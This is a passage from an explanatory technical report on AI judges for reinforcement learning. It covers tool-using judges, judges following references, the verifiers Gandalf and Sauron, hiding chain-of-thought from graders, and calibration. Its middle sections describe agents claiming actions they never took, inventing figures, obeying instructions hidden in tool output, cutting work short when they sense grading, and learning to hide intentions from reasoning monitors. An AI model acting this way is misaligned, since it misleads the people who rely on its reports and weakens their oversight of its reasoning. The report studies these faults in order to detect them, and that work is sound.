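A judge can write a program that runs without errors but checks the wrong thing. In the example of the letter in capitals, TIR-Judge's program counted only capital Os, although the user hadn't excluded lowercase ones. This didn't affect the result, because both letters had more than 40 capital Os, but it could have if the threshold had been 61. In the self-trained version, training reduced the rate of syntax errors in the judge's code from 4.95% to 1.20%. These figures include only errors that the interpreter reports, so they don't cover misread requirements.

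The judge may also choose the wrong tool. Findeis and colleagues inspected 30 of their system's mistakes and found that it had picked an unsuitable tool in 9. In some of these, it checked facts when the better answer had refused an unsafe request. In 18 of the 30, tools failed to correct a mistake that the judge also made without them.

Peng and colleagues measured how much this lowers accuracy by choosing the right check for each benchmark themselves. Accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 52.9% to 73.1% for the version built on Llama 3 8B, but only from 68.2% to 70.1% for GPT-4o mini. A weaker judge may therefore gain more from a fixed rule that assigns a tool to each criterion than from a better tool. A rubric makes such a rule easy to apply because the developer can assign the tools in advance.

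Unnecessary tool calls did less harm on average. On chat and safety tasks, where tools were little help, Findeis and colleagues' system still used them for about a quarter of the pairs, and agreement fell by less than 2%.

Search can fail before the judge reads anything. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines a reward called KnowRL that looks up Wikipedia pages by title. Open-ended questions have no title to look up, so the lookup contributes no signal. The Wikipedia index in OpenReward dates from 2018, so a judge would find no support there for a correct statement about a later event.

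When a search returns results, the judge has to assess whether they are reliable. In Findeis and colleagues' system, the language model does this with no separate check on the source. A false claim that many websites repeat may therefore pass as a well-supported fact.

### Following a reference without deriving the answer

How readily judges believe what is in front of them is the subject of Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*. They tested seven judges with up to 27 billion parameters on the arguments of tool calls, which are the values that an agent passes to a tool. The judges usually saw a shortened history, with each earlier tool result cut after 1,000 characters. (Judges that work through an agent's files and full action logs face a harder version of this problem.)

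In one example, an agent correctly requests details of a rental car by its ID, but all four judges rejected the request. The ID had appeared at character 2,946 of an earlier search result, so it was missing from the judges' input.

Ma and colleagues set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of all correct values. On a benchmark with long tool results, the judges' acceptance rates were 56–81 percentage points lower for correct values whose source had been cut than for correct values that were visible. Ma and colleagues call this difference the derivation gap.

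Missing information can't be the whole explanation. On another benchmark, nothing was cut, and the judges could read each argument's default value in the tool's description. They still accepted correct defaults 14–51 percentage points less often than values that appeared in the conversation. For 142 of these defaults, pointing out the default again changed acceptance by at most about 6 percentage points, but writing out why the default applied raised acceptance to between 73% and 88%.

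Another experiment tested whether judges could tell a correct value from wrong ones. In 257 cases, the researchers moved the correct value into a list of eight entries from an earlier tool result. When it was second in the list, where the judges could see it, the four judges tested had AUROCs between 0.92 and 1.00. When it was last, past the cut and out of view, their AUROCs fell to between 0.40 and 0.49. When the hidden correct value was compared with a wrong value still in view, the AUROCs were 0.27 to 0.40, so the judges tended to prefer the wrong value they could see.

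The remedy, DeRef, gives the judge a better reference. A separate model reads the full history, but not the proposed value, and writes down what the value should be and where it comes from. The judge then reads this reference along with its usual input. AUROC rose by 0.01 to 0.22 for all four judges on all three benchmarks, and reached at least 0.98 in the experiment with the hidden value.

Giving the judge the reference helped more than letting it reason. On one benchmark, with the full history, the largest judge's AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.90 when it reasoned before scoring, and to 0.96 when it had the reference but did not reason. When the model that writes the reference could see the proposed value, it named a wrong value as the expected one up to six times as often as when the value was hidden. This fits Zhou's finding that judges catch far more wrong answers if they commit to their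 own solution before using the candidate's.

But judges also follow a reference when it's wrong. Ma and colleagues replaced the correct value in the reference with a wrong one and changed nothing else. On two of the benchmarks, acceptance of correct values fell by 15–57 points and acceptance of wrong values rose by 20–58.

These judges ran no tools, mostly scored without reasoning, and included no frontier models, so a stronger judge may be more skeptical. But a search result or a program's output enters a judge's input in much the same way as these references did, so a judge that runs a faulty check may be more confident in a wrong verdict than a judge that runs no check. Ma and colleagues warn that someone could write a misleading tool result to get a wrong value accepted.

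In GRPO, an error of this kind doesn't cancel out when the judge compares every answer to a prompt with the same wrong reference. Suppose six of eight answers are correct and two contain the same wrong value as the reference. If the judge gives 1 to those two and 0 to the rest, the wrong answers each get an advantage of +1.73 and the correct ones −0.58. Using a fresh reference for each answer would make the errors less uniform, but the judge would then hold the answers to different standards. A developer could instead derive two or three references independently for each prompt and skip the prompts where the references disagree.

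## Judging work that lies in files and action logs

An agent is a language model that carries out a task with tools, and its final message may contain very little of its work. An agent asked to value a company may build a spreadsheet with a dozen linked tabs and then reply only that the file is ready. It may also act outside of files, such as by booking a table, emailing the guests and changing a calendar to plan a dinner. A judge that reads only the final message has to either accept the agent's claims without checking them or refuse credit for work it can't see.

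In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 100 personal-assistant tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 had carried out. One judge, AutoRubric, grades each criterion in a separate call to a language model, here GPT-5.6 Sol. Given only the user's request and the agent's last message, it wrongly rejected 557 criteria, nearly a third of those the agent had met, and wrongly credited 131, about a sixth of those it hadn't. A policy trained on a reward like this would probably learn to describe its work at length, whether or not it had done the work.

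The final state and the action log provide better evidence. The final state is the files, calendar entries and other data as they stand when the agent stops. The action log, also called the trace or trajectory, records the agent's messages, its tool calls and what the tools returned.

### Outcome and process criteria

An outcome criterion concerns what the agent produced, such as whether a report contains the right total. A process criterion concerns how the agent worked, such as whether it consulted a required source, took steps in the right order, or reported the same figures its tools returned. Sanayei and colleagues had a language model sort their 2,586 criteria by the hardest evidence each one needs, and it labeled 2,175 as outcome criteria and 411 as process criteria.

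Process criteria matter because some actions leave no trace in the final state. If an agent emails private data to a stranger while writing a report, the report won't show it. An agent can also invent a figure that happens to be right, and a policy rewarded for this will invent figures that are wrong.

But a process criterion can be too narrow. If the rubric requires one particular tool, an agent that gets the same figures from an equally good source fails. Sanayei and colleagues therefore instruct their own judge to accept any method that gives the required result, unless the criterion names a method.

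### Bankers' verdicts on 2,464 criteria

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, November 2026) introduced BankerVerifierBench, a test for judges of this kind. It contains 24 investment-banking tasks, such as valuing a company or modeling a merger, drawn from a larger set that takes a banker an average of five hours per task. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-5 did twelve tasks each and produced spreadsheets, slides and documents. Each task has a rubric of 67 to 128 yes/no criteria, with 2,464 in total.

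Two practicing investment bankers judged every criterion independently, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The two bankers agreed on 92.1% of the criteria. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. According to the final labels, the agents met 66.3% of the criteria. Two people who each randomly marked 66.3% of the criteria as met would agree about 55% of the time, so kappa is (0.921 − 0.553)/(1 − 0.553) = 0.82. Agreement is high, but the bankers still disagreed on almost 200 criteria, so a judge can't be expected to match every label.

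A judge that credited every criterion would be right 66.3% of the time without finding a single fault. Dücker and colleagues therefore measure F1 on the unmet criteria. If a judge catches $c$ unmet criteria, wrongly credits $m$ and wrongly refuses $r$ that the agent had met, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{2c + m + r}$$

The judge that credits everything scores 0, and one that refuses everything scores 0.504.

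### Gandalf

Dücker and colleagues had language models identify what a judge must do to check each criterion and group the results. The largest group, 21% of the criteria, requires recalculating a figure from its inputs. Others require the judge to inspect layout, trace a value from one file to another, or know accounting conventions.

A judge called Gandalf follows three principles drawn from this analysis. The first is that the judge chooses its own checks. It has a terminal and a file editor, and for each criterion it decides which files to open and what code to run. Gandalf resembles the tool-using judges of the previous section, but its code examines a whole workspace instead of a single answer.

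The second principle is that the judge works in the agent's own environment, with the same software and data tools. Once a program has extracted the text from a spreadsheet, a cell that contains a formula looks identical to one with the same number typed in, but only the formula updates when someone changes an assumption. Gandalf can open the original spreadsheet and tell them apart. It starts after the agent has finished and uses a temporary copy of the files, so it can't repair or damage the work it is grading.

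The third principle is domain guidance. Gandalf's prompt includes a set of banking conventions and inspection rules, which the developer writes once for all the tasks.

Dücker and colleagues compared Gandalf with three existing judges. Archipelago compares snapshots of the files from before and after the agent's work, then grades the text extracted from the changed documents. Agent-as-a-Judge follows a fixed workflow to find and read files. AutoRubric read the full action log but not the files, whereas in Sanayei and colleagues' test it had only the final message. The researchers also ran all four judges on OpenClaw, their internal set of 396 criteria for personal-assistant tasks. All the judges in the next table used Gemini 3 Flash.

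| Judge | F1, banking | Wrong verdicts, banking | F1, OpenClaw | Wrong verdicts, OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 0.864 | 9.2% | 0.955 | 5.3% |
| Archipelago | 0.852 | 10.3% | 0.842 | 21.8% |
| AutoRubric | below 0.864 | 11.1% | 0.934 | 7.6% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 0.702 | 18.5% | 0.827 | 19.8% |

Gandalf's lead over Archipelago on the banking tasks could be noise. Its lead on OpenClaw is large, probably because many OpenClaw criteria concern messages, bookings and other changes that extracted text doesn't record well. AutoRubric did well on OpenClaw without opening any files, because the log shows whether the agent sent a message.

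With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, Gandalf's lead over Archipelago on the banking tasks grew to 0.127 (0.892 against 0.765), mostly because Archipelago became too strict. It wrongly rejected 238 more criteria per run than its Gemini version did, and wrongly credited 27 fewer.

All four judges were weak on criteria about visual presentation and criteria that trace a value across sheets or files. Gandalf was wrong on 16.1% of the first kind and 15.4% of the second, but on only 4.8% of criteria that compare a number in the file with a given number. The other three judges were each wrong on at least 14% of both weak kinds.

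### Which parts of Gandalf matter

Gandalf's F1 stayed between 0.873 and 0.881 with or without the domain guidance and the environment's data tools, and none of the differences was statistically clear. Dücker and colleagues suggest that the data tools added little because the agent had already saved much of the relevant data in its workspace, and because many criteria include the expected value.

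The guidance made Gandalf stricter. The share of criteria it marked as unmet rose by 2.2 percentage points, so it caught more real failures but also rejected more good work.

These tests didn't remove Gandalf's terminal or its freedom to choose its own checks, so they don't measure how much either contributes. A comparison with RewardKit, a judge that another team developed at about the same time, gives some indication. RewardKit also lets an agent inspect the original files in the task's environment. With GPT-5.4-Mini, it scored 0.884 on the banking tasks and Gandalf scored 0.883. Since the two separate implementations did almost equally well, their shared approach probably explains most of the accuracy.

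The choice of underlying model mattered more than either feature. Gandalf's F1 ranged from 0.719 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 0.895 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The number of criteria per session mattered less, with an F1 of 0.858 for 64 criteria, 0.880 for 16 and 0.870 for 4.

### Sauron: checking each claim against its source

A judge with access to all the evidence can still overlook some of it or report something that isn't there. In October 2026, Sanayei and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, published Sauron, a judge they built to prevent this. They compared it with Gandalf, which Dücker and colleagues had described in a workshop paper.

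Sauron divides the work among several calls to language models. A small model first groups criteria that are likely to need the same evidence. An investigator then examines each group, using bounded queries to retrieve small parts of the log and files instead of receiving them in full. A broad query searches the log or lists files, and a targeted one reads a particular value or event. By default, a query shows at most 6,000 characters of an event, but the investigator can request the rest. The judges that Ma, Wang and colleagues tested could not request the missing text when their input was cut.

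When the investigator finds something relevant, it submits a claim $x$ with an evidence type $t$ and a locator $\ell$ that identifies the source. A separate evidence verifier retrieves the source and checks the claim. A program can check exact claims, such as those about a stored value or the order of two events. If a claim needs interpretation, a language model reads only the claim and the cited passage, without the investigator's earlier reasoning, and decides whether the passage fully supports the claim. The investigator gets rejected claims back with a reason and can revise them.

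The investigator then proposes a verdict for each criterion. A separate verdict finalizer accepts a verdict only if verified claims support it. Each accepted verdict comes with a receipt that lists those claims and their sources, so a person can look up why a criterion failed. If the investigator runs out of budget before deciding, the criterion counts as unmet and is marked as missing evidence.

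Sanayei and colleagues illustrate this with a user who wants an agent to track February spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replies only that it has updated the report, but the log contains 51 events. The rubric has 30 criteria, and the table shows three of these criteria.

| Criterion | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The stored house-fund goal is $20,000 | The final state contains $20,000 | Met |
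| The Amazon total in the report matches the account data | The report has $1,147, but the account data in the log give $1,832.48 | Unmet |
| The agent consulted the Chase account before reporting the total | The log has the lookup before the report | Met |

For the house-fund goal, the investigator finds the relevant entry with a broad query and reads it with a targeted one. It then claims that the stored goal is $20,000 and gives the locator budget.house_fund.goal, and a program compares the claimed value with the value stored there.

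Checking the Amazon total requires both the final state and the log. The final state contains only the wrong total and nothing that shows it is wrong, while the log contains the correct one. The investigator can reuse the account lookup it found in the log for the third criterion, and only has to check that the lookup came before the report. If the investigator also claimed that the agent had emailed the report, the evidence verifier would look for the cited source, fail to find it and reject the claim.

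Claims that something didn't happen need particular care, because an investigator who finds nothing may have searched for the wrong words. To verify that the agent never called a certain tool, a program checks every recorded call. When a criterion in a large group contains a word such as "every", another check tests whether the evidence covers all the cases.

### Sauron's results

Two people graded each of the 2,586 criteria. They agreed on 95%, and a senior annotator resolved the rest. The next table shows each judge's F1 on unmet criteria. Every judge runs on GPT-5.6 Sol.

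| Judge | Reads the action log | All criteria | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | yes | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Gandalf | no | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Archipelago | no | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| AutoRubric | no | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | yes | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.46 |

Sauron also scored highest with each of the seven other models tested. Averaged over all eight, it beat Gandalf 0.94 to 0.87 on process criteria, but only 0.93 to 0.92 on outcome criteria.

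Gandalf's 0.90 on process criteria is surprisingly high for a judge that couldn't see the process. Some actions leave evidence in the final state, but Sanayei and colleagues point out that a judge may also infer from the agent's message that the agent did the work. That inference is reliable only if the agent is honest.

Switching off parts of Sauron roughly shows what each contributes. On a mixed set of 860 verdicts, F1 fell by 0.15 without access to the log, and by 0.03 when the judge accepted claims without checking them. Giving the investigator the full log at once raised F1 by 0.01, so bounded queries mainly save computation.

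Sanayei and colleagues also read all 65 cases in which Sauron disagreed with the human labels. In 48 of them, Sauron had applied the criterion more strictly than the annotators. For example, one criterion required the report to give the next Amazon Prime billing date as May 22, 2026. The report gave only "May 22", so Sauron marked the criterion unmet, but the annotators marked it met. In 62 of the 65 cases, the dispute was over how to read the criterion, not what the agent had done. Clearer criteria might resolve disputes like these, but more thorough investigation won't.

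### Planted faults

To test whether judges notice misconduct, Sanayei and colleagues edited recorded tasks to create 637 pairs, 49 for each of 13 kinds of fault. One version in each pair contains the fault and the other is a clean control. In one kind of pair, the agent's message claims an action it never took, while in the control it claims an action it did take. Other faults include an email nobody requested, a tool call that reports success without changing anything, and an agent that follows instructions hidden in a tool's output.

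| Judge | Faults caught | False alarms on controls |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |
| AutoRubric, with the full log | 84% | 13% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 78% | 42% |
| Gandalf, with the full log | 74% | 7% |
| Archipelago | 58% | 50% |
| Gandalf | 52% | 43% |
| AutoRubric | 51% | 68% |

Without the log, Gandalf and AutoRubric could hardly distinguish the faulty versions from the clean ones. The log improved both, but they still missed many faults that Sauron caught. The gap was largest where the log and the final state disagreed. When a stored value had been changed so that it no longer matched the agent's report, Sauron's detection rate was 90 percentage points above its false alarm rate, while Gandalf's detection rate with the full log was 27 points below its false alarm rate.

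AutoRubric with the full log did even worse on these pairs, with a difference of 94 points below zero. It can't see the final state, but a judge guessing without the evidence should get a difference near zero. So low a result suggests that the wording or construction of the pairs led it to the wrong verdict nearly every time. Results on this family of faults may therefore overstate how badly the other judges handle real mismatches.

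The test also includes only faults that the researchers thought of. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show how well Sauron would resist a policy trained to exploit it, and that an agent could write text in its files to influence the judge.

### Each team's judge wins its own comparison

Dücker and colleagues found that Gandalf was the best judge overall, while Sanayei and colleagues found that Sauron was. No neutral party ran either comparison, and the results depend heavily on how a team sets up the competing judges.

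On personal-assistant tasks, AutoRubric scored 0.934 when Dücker and colleagues gave it the full log, and 0.65 when Sanayei and colleagues gave it only the final message. The tasks and underlying models also differed, but the missing log must explain much of the gap.

Gandalf also had less information in Sanayei and colleagues' main comparison. They followed its released interface, which doesn't supply the log, and gave it no domain guidance. In the banking tests, Dücker and colleagues had put the log in the workspace as a file that Gandalf could open. The missing guidance probably made little difference, given the tests above, but the missing log may explain much of Sauron's lead on process criteria. In the fault tests, Gandalf received the log, but as one long text in its input instead of a file it could search.

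The evidence from TRAIL, a public benchmark of 148 agent logs, is more independent because other researchers collected and labeled the errors. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron found 73% of the error locations that annotators had marked in logs of general-assistant tasks, while Gandalf found 53%. On software tasks, Sauron found 43% and Gandalf found 24%. But Sauron identified both the location and the correct type for only 10% of the marked errors in software tasks, so it was far from reliable there.

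Other researchers can repeat only part of this work. BankerVerifierBench and the code for both judges are public, but OpenClaw is private, and Sanayei and colleagues' personal-assistant tasks come from an internal collection. The obvious next test would be to run Sauron on BankerVerifierBench, where it has no published score.

### From yes/no verdicts to a reward

Nobody has reported training a policy with either judge. Dücker and colleagues say they didn't test whether a more accurate judge trains better agents, and Sanayei and colleagues leave this to future work. Wan, Zhang and colleagues used a different judge's ratings to train agents that operate a computer.

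Both judges return only met or unmet, without a probability, so a developer can't measure whether they are calibrated. A criterion that the judge could barely decide counts as much as an obvious one. Sauron's marker for missing evidence could help a little, since a developer could leave the marked criteria out of the total instead of counting them as failures.

A long rubric still gives a graded reward. Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash wrongly credited 13.8% of the unmet banking criteria and wrongly refused 6.8% of the met ones. If these rates held for all work and every criterion had the same weight, work that met a share $q$ of the criteria would on average receive

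$$0.932\,q + 0.138\,(1-q) = 0.138 + 0.794\,q$$

GRPO's advantage formula cancels both constants, so errors at uniform rates would only add noise. With about 100 criteria and independent errors, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.03, or three criteria. That is much smaller than the gap between a good spreadsheet and a bad one, but it could easily change the order of eight similar ones.

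The real error rates won't be uniform, because a policy can learn which failures the judge credits. The balance between wrongly credited and wrongly refused criteria therefore matters more in training than it does in the F1 score. When Gandalf used GPT-6.1-Sol instead of Gemini 3 Flash, its F1 was about the same (0.849 and 0.864), but wrongly credited criteria fell from 115 to 22 per run, while wrongly refused ones rose from 111 to 266. The stricter version might slow learning, but it would give a policy far fewer undeserved rewards to learn from.

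### What the judge may see

A judge of process criteria needs a log that the agent can't alter, or the agent could fake a record of any step. The complete record may also contain the agent's private reasoning, the text in which it plans its actions. This text can be the best evidence of cheating, because the agent may write that it is going to make up a number.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, one guideline is that automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If the reasoning affected its reward, the model could learn to hide its intentions from the people and programs that monitor that reasoning.

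The advantage formula shows how this could happen. Suppose two of eight answers contain an invented Amazon total, and the judge doesn't notice this from the files. In one of the two, the policy's reasoning includes a plan to invent the number. If the judge reads the reasoning, it gives that answer 0 and the other seven 1. The answer with the stated plan gets an advantage of −2.65, while the other invented total gets +0.38, the same as the honest answers. Training then teaches the policy to invent numbers without mentioning it in its reasoning.

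If the judge compares the total with the account data in the log, it gives both cheating answers 0, regardless of the admission. Logs and files can therefore replace some of the evidence lost when the developer hides the reasoning from the judge. A separate monitor can still read the reasoning and alert people, as long as its verdict doesn't affect the reward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model is easier to monitor if it states in its reasoning that it intends to cheat.

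Evidence that such training does harm in practice is limited. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several recent models. It found no clear reduction in how well monitors could use the models' reasoning, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough of this training would make reasoning less useful for monitoring, and it hasn't changed its policy. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

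Developers can also easily expose a model's private reasoning to the judge by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of the reasoning texts to the reward function while Anthropic trained Claude Mythos. The same error affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time. A developer who gives a judge complete action logs needs to remove the private reasoning first and test that the removal works.

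Removing it doesn't solve the whole problem, because an agent can also admit to cheating in a message, a note or a code comment. In one kind of fault in Sanayei and colleagues' test, the agent states that it cut its work short because someone seemed to be grading it. A judge that catches this is useful for evaluation, but if the same criterion supplied the reward, the policy could satisfy it by cutting the work short without saying so. Checking whether the agent finished the work would avoid rewarding the agent for leaving out the statement.

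## How sure a judge should be after reasoning and using tools

A judge that writes an analysis first often reaches better verdicts, but its token probabilities stop showing how sure it is. Suppose a judge reads a borderline answer many times. In 70% of its analyses it concludes that the answer meets the criterion, and in 30% that it doesn't. Once an analysis has ended with "so the criterion is met", the next word is almost certain to be "met", and the judge might give it a probability of 0.999. Its overall probability is then

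$$0.7 \times 0.999 + 0.3 \times 0.001 \approx 0.70$$

but a single run shows only 0.999 or 0.001. The uncertainty lies in which analysis the judge happens to write.

After a judge writes an analysis, its token probabilities are almost the same as its sampled verdicts, so for GRPO they lose the advantage of being less noisy.

### How reasoning narrows the scores

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured how widely judges spread their probability over ratings from 1 to 9 when they rated answers with or without a brief explanation first. With the ratings rescaled to 0 to 1, GPT-4o's standard deviation was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. When GPT-4o had to name the better of two answers, the standard deviation fell from 0.065 without an explanation to 0.002 with one.

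The lost spread contained useful information. With the average rating as the score, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was 79.3% accurate without an explanation and 72.7% accurate with one. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only slightly, from 88.0% to 87.4%. Some of the smaller judges needed the explanation when they had to name a winner outright. These were 2024 models writing short explanations, so the result doesn't contradict the gains from judges trained to reason at length.

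Newer models show the same narrowing. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) tested judges that check a claim against a source, write an analysis and then give a yes/no verdict. On three public datasets, GPT-4.1-mini gave its verdict a probability above 0.999 in at least 99.4% of cases. This probability was no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones (AUROC 0.37 to 0.52), though it was much more informative on some of a company's private criteria.

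*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) explains that a judge that writes out its reasoning has already committed to a verdict there, and the verdict token only repeats it. For comparison, the judge in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) writes no reasoning, and its probabilities separated right from wrong verdicts with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.88, though on different datasets.

Developers often can't get the probabilities anyway. According to Qi and colleagues, as of March 2026 Anthropic provided none for its Claude models, and OpenAI hid them whenever its models reasoned.

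### Running the judge several times

The most direct remedy is to run the judge $k$ times and use the share of "met" verdicts as the score. Each run samples a new analysis, so the share estimates the judge's overall probability $p$ of saying "met". If the runs are independent, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}$$

| Judge's true share of "met" verdicts | 5 runs | 10 runs | 25 runs | 100 runs |
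|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Halving the error takes four times as many runs. Ten runs separate a clear success from a clear failure, but they can't reliably rank similar answers. If the judge would say "met" 80% of the time for one answer and 70% for another, ten runs of each put the two in the wrong order 22% of the time and tie them another 18%. Even eight "met" verdicts out of eight don't prove that the judge would always say "met", because a judge that says it 69% of the time would still produce that result one time in twenty.

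The bigger weakness is that the share measures how often the judge returns "met", not how often the criterion is met, and more runs don't fix that. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 classified 774 agent reports eight times each and gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of them. This is good evidence that the verdicts are repeatable, but a judge that misreads a criterion the same way every time would also give identical verdicts.

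In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested vote shares on judges that reason before picking the better of two answers. They tried 5 to 30 runs and got the best calibration for most models at about 10. With more runs, the judges tended to become overconfident. Vote shares made Llama judges overconfident and Qwen judges underconfident, so a developer has to compare the shares with labels before reading them as probabilities.

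Averaging also can't spread out scores that cluster at one end of the scale. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which grades solutions to research-level mathematics problems, averaged 64 calls per solution for two GPT-OSS judges, whose scores covered most of the ten-point scale. Qwen3-235B's scores clustered near 10, so averaging more of them would mainly give a more precise number near 10.

### Asking for a probability

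A developer can instead prompt the judge to end its analysis by stating how likely the criterion is to be met. In choosing this number, the judge can take into account that analyses of this kind are sometimes wrong. The verdict token's probability only measures how likely the judge is to write that verdict next, which the analysis has already settled.

Judges rarely use this freedom well without training. The judge in *LiteSearch-VL* (2026) had to rate its confidence as 0, 1 or 2, and it chose 2 in all 14,400 judgments. Most of those judgments compared a short answer with a known one, so high confidence was often reasonable, but a rating that never changes can't help identify errors. Radharapu and colleagues got better results when they also prompted the judge to express doubt in its analysis.

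Training with a scoring rule such as the Brier penalty encourages the judge to state an accurate probability that its verdict is correct. If 80% of its analyses of a certain kind reach the right conclusion, training favors stating 0.8, even when every analysis sounds certain. A reward based only on whether the verdict is correct does not encourage accurate probabilities, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that it will produce an overconfident model.

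That paper also points out that when the label is known, the developer can apply the scoring rule directly to the model's output probabilities, which reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning without the sampling noise. For a reasoning judge, the developer could use reinforcement learning to train the analysis and train the final probability directly.

*Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained a judge with reinforcement learning to explain and rate solutions. On competition mathematics problems, the judge's ratings varied less than the untrained model's and separated correct from incorrect solutions more widely.

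The main weakness of this remedy is the labels. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict GPT-5.4's scores, so a prediction counts as accurate if it matches GPT-5.4's score, even when that score is wrong. Labels from answer keys avoid this problem, but what the judge learns from them may not carry over to subjects without answer keys.

### Correcting the final score

Fitting a correction such as Platt scaling to the verdict token's probability doesn't help much, because the correction relies on differences in that probability between verdicts. If nearly every verdict has a probability above 0.999 and the small remaining differences don't track correctness, the best fit gives every verdict roughly the same confidence. A correction that reversed the ranking of verdicts could raise an AUROC of 0.37 to 0.63, but it would treat high probability as a sign of error, and there is no good reason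 to expect that pattern to hold on the next dataset.

The correction needs a better input, which Qi and colleagues take from the judge's written analysis. One measure is the share of intermediate conclusions that agree with the verdict. If a judge checks five claims, finds four supported and one unsupported, and still answers "yes", the share is 0.8. Another measure is how much of the text the judge quotes appears in the source. A logistic regression fitted to labeled verdicts combines seven such measures into one confidence score.

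This raised GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC to between 0.72 and 0.91 on the three public datasets, with only one run of the judge. On samples of 500 cases from two of the datasets, the regression scored 0.67 and 0.74, while a method based on agreement among five runs scored 0.65 and 0.58. The regression failed on a criterion about overpromising, with an AUROC of 0.46, probably because the judge's analysis contained few separate claims to count. Regressions fitted on one dataset mostly transferred poorly to others.

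Radharapu and colleagues use the judge's internal activations instead, which requires access to the model's weights. They fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations at the last token, to predict whether the verdict is right. They train it on 4,000 labeled pairs, with the Brier score as the loss. The table compares the probe's calibration error (ECE) with that of stated confidence and vote shares. The judges are a 70-billion-parameter Llama and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, neither fine-tuned for judging.

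| Test set | Judge | Stated confidence | Vote share | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | Llama | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| PPE Correctness | Qwen | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| JudgeBench | Llama | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench | Qwen | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench | Llama | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| RewardBench | Qwen | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe did best on PPE Correctness, which supplied part of its training data, and on JudgeBench, which it had not seen in training. It was underconfident on the easier RewardBench. The comparison favors the probe because only it was trained on labels. Platt scaling fitted to the same 4,000 pairs might have considerably improved the results in the other two columns.

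The probe also improved the level of confidence much more than the ranking. On JudgeBench, its AUROC, which measures ranking, was 0.71 for Qwen and 0.58 for Llama, compared with 0.69 and 0.58 for stated confidence. The small effect on ranking limits the probe's value for GRPO, where errors in level that all the answers in a group share cancel out.

These numbers all describe confidence in a verdict, so a developer has to convert them before using them as rewards. A confidence of 0.9 in "met" gives a reward of 0.9, and the same confidence in "unmet" gives 0.1.

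### Updating on a tool's result

A tool gives the judge evidence from outside its own reasoning, and Bayes' rule determines how far that evidence should move it. Suppose the judge has read a program and gives a calibrated probability of 0.6 that it meets a criterion. The judge then runs a check. From labeled examples, the developer knows that the check passes 98% of answers that meet the criterion and 10% of those that don't. After a pass,

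$$P(\text{met} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.98}{0.6 \times 0.98 + 0.4 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.588}{0.628} \approx 0.94$$

and after a fail,

$$P(\text{met} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.02}{0.6 \times 0.02 + 0.4 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.012}{0.372} \approx 0.03$$

Running the same program again adds no evidence, because it returns the same result. A judge that counted a second pass as new evidence would wrongly raise its probability to 0.99. Similarly, if ten runs of a judge all write the same test, their agreement provides about as much evidence as one run.

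Now suppose the check tests the wrong thing, so that 70% of answers pass whether or not they meet the criterion. The result then gives no information about the criterion, and the probability should stay at 0.6. A judge that updates as if the check were valid still gives 0.94 after a pass and 0.03 after a fail, although 60% of the answers in both groups meet the criterion. Using the tool worsens its calibration error from 0 to 0.41 and its Brier score from 0.24 to 0.42.

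A developer can allow for this. If one in five of the judge's programs tests the wrong thing in this way, the pass rates become 92% for answers that meet the criterion and 22% for those that don't. A pass then raises the probability only to 0.86, and a fail lowers it to 0.13. The rates also depend on the source of the answers. If half of a policy's wrong answers begin to pass an otherwise sound check, a pass raises the probability only to 0.75.

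A judge should usually update less on search results. The web has pages on nearly everything, so a search can find apparent support even for false claims. Suppose it finds support for 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones. A judge that gave a claim a 0.6 probability of being true should then raise it only to 0.69 after finding support.

### Overconfidence with search and with code

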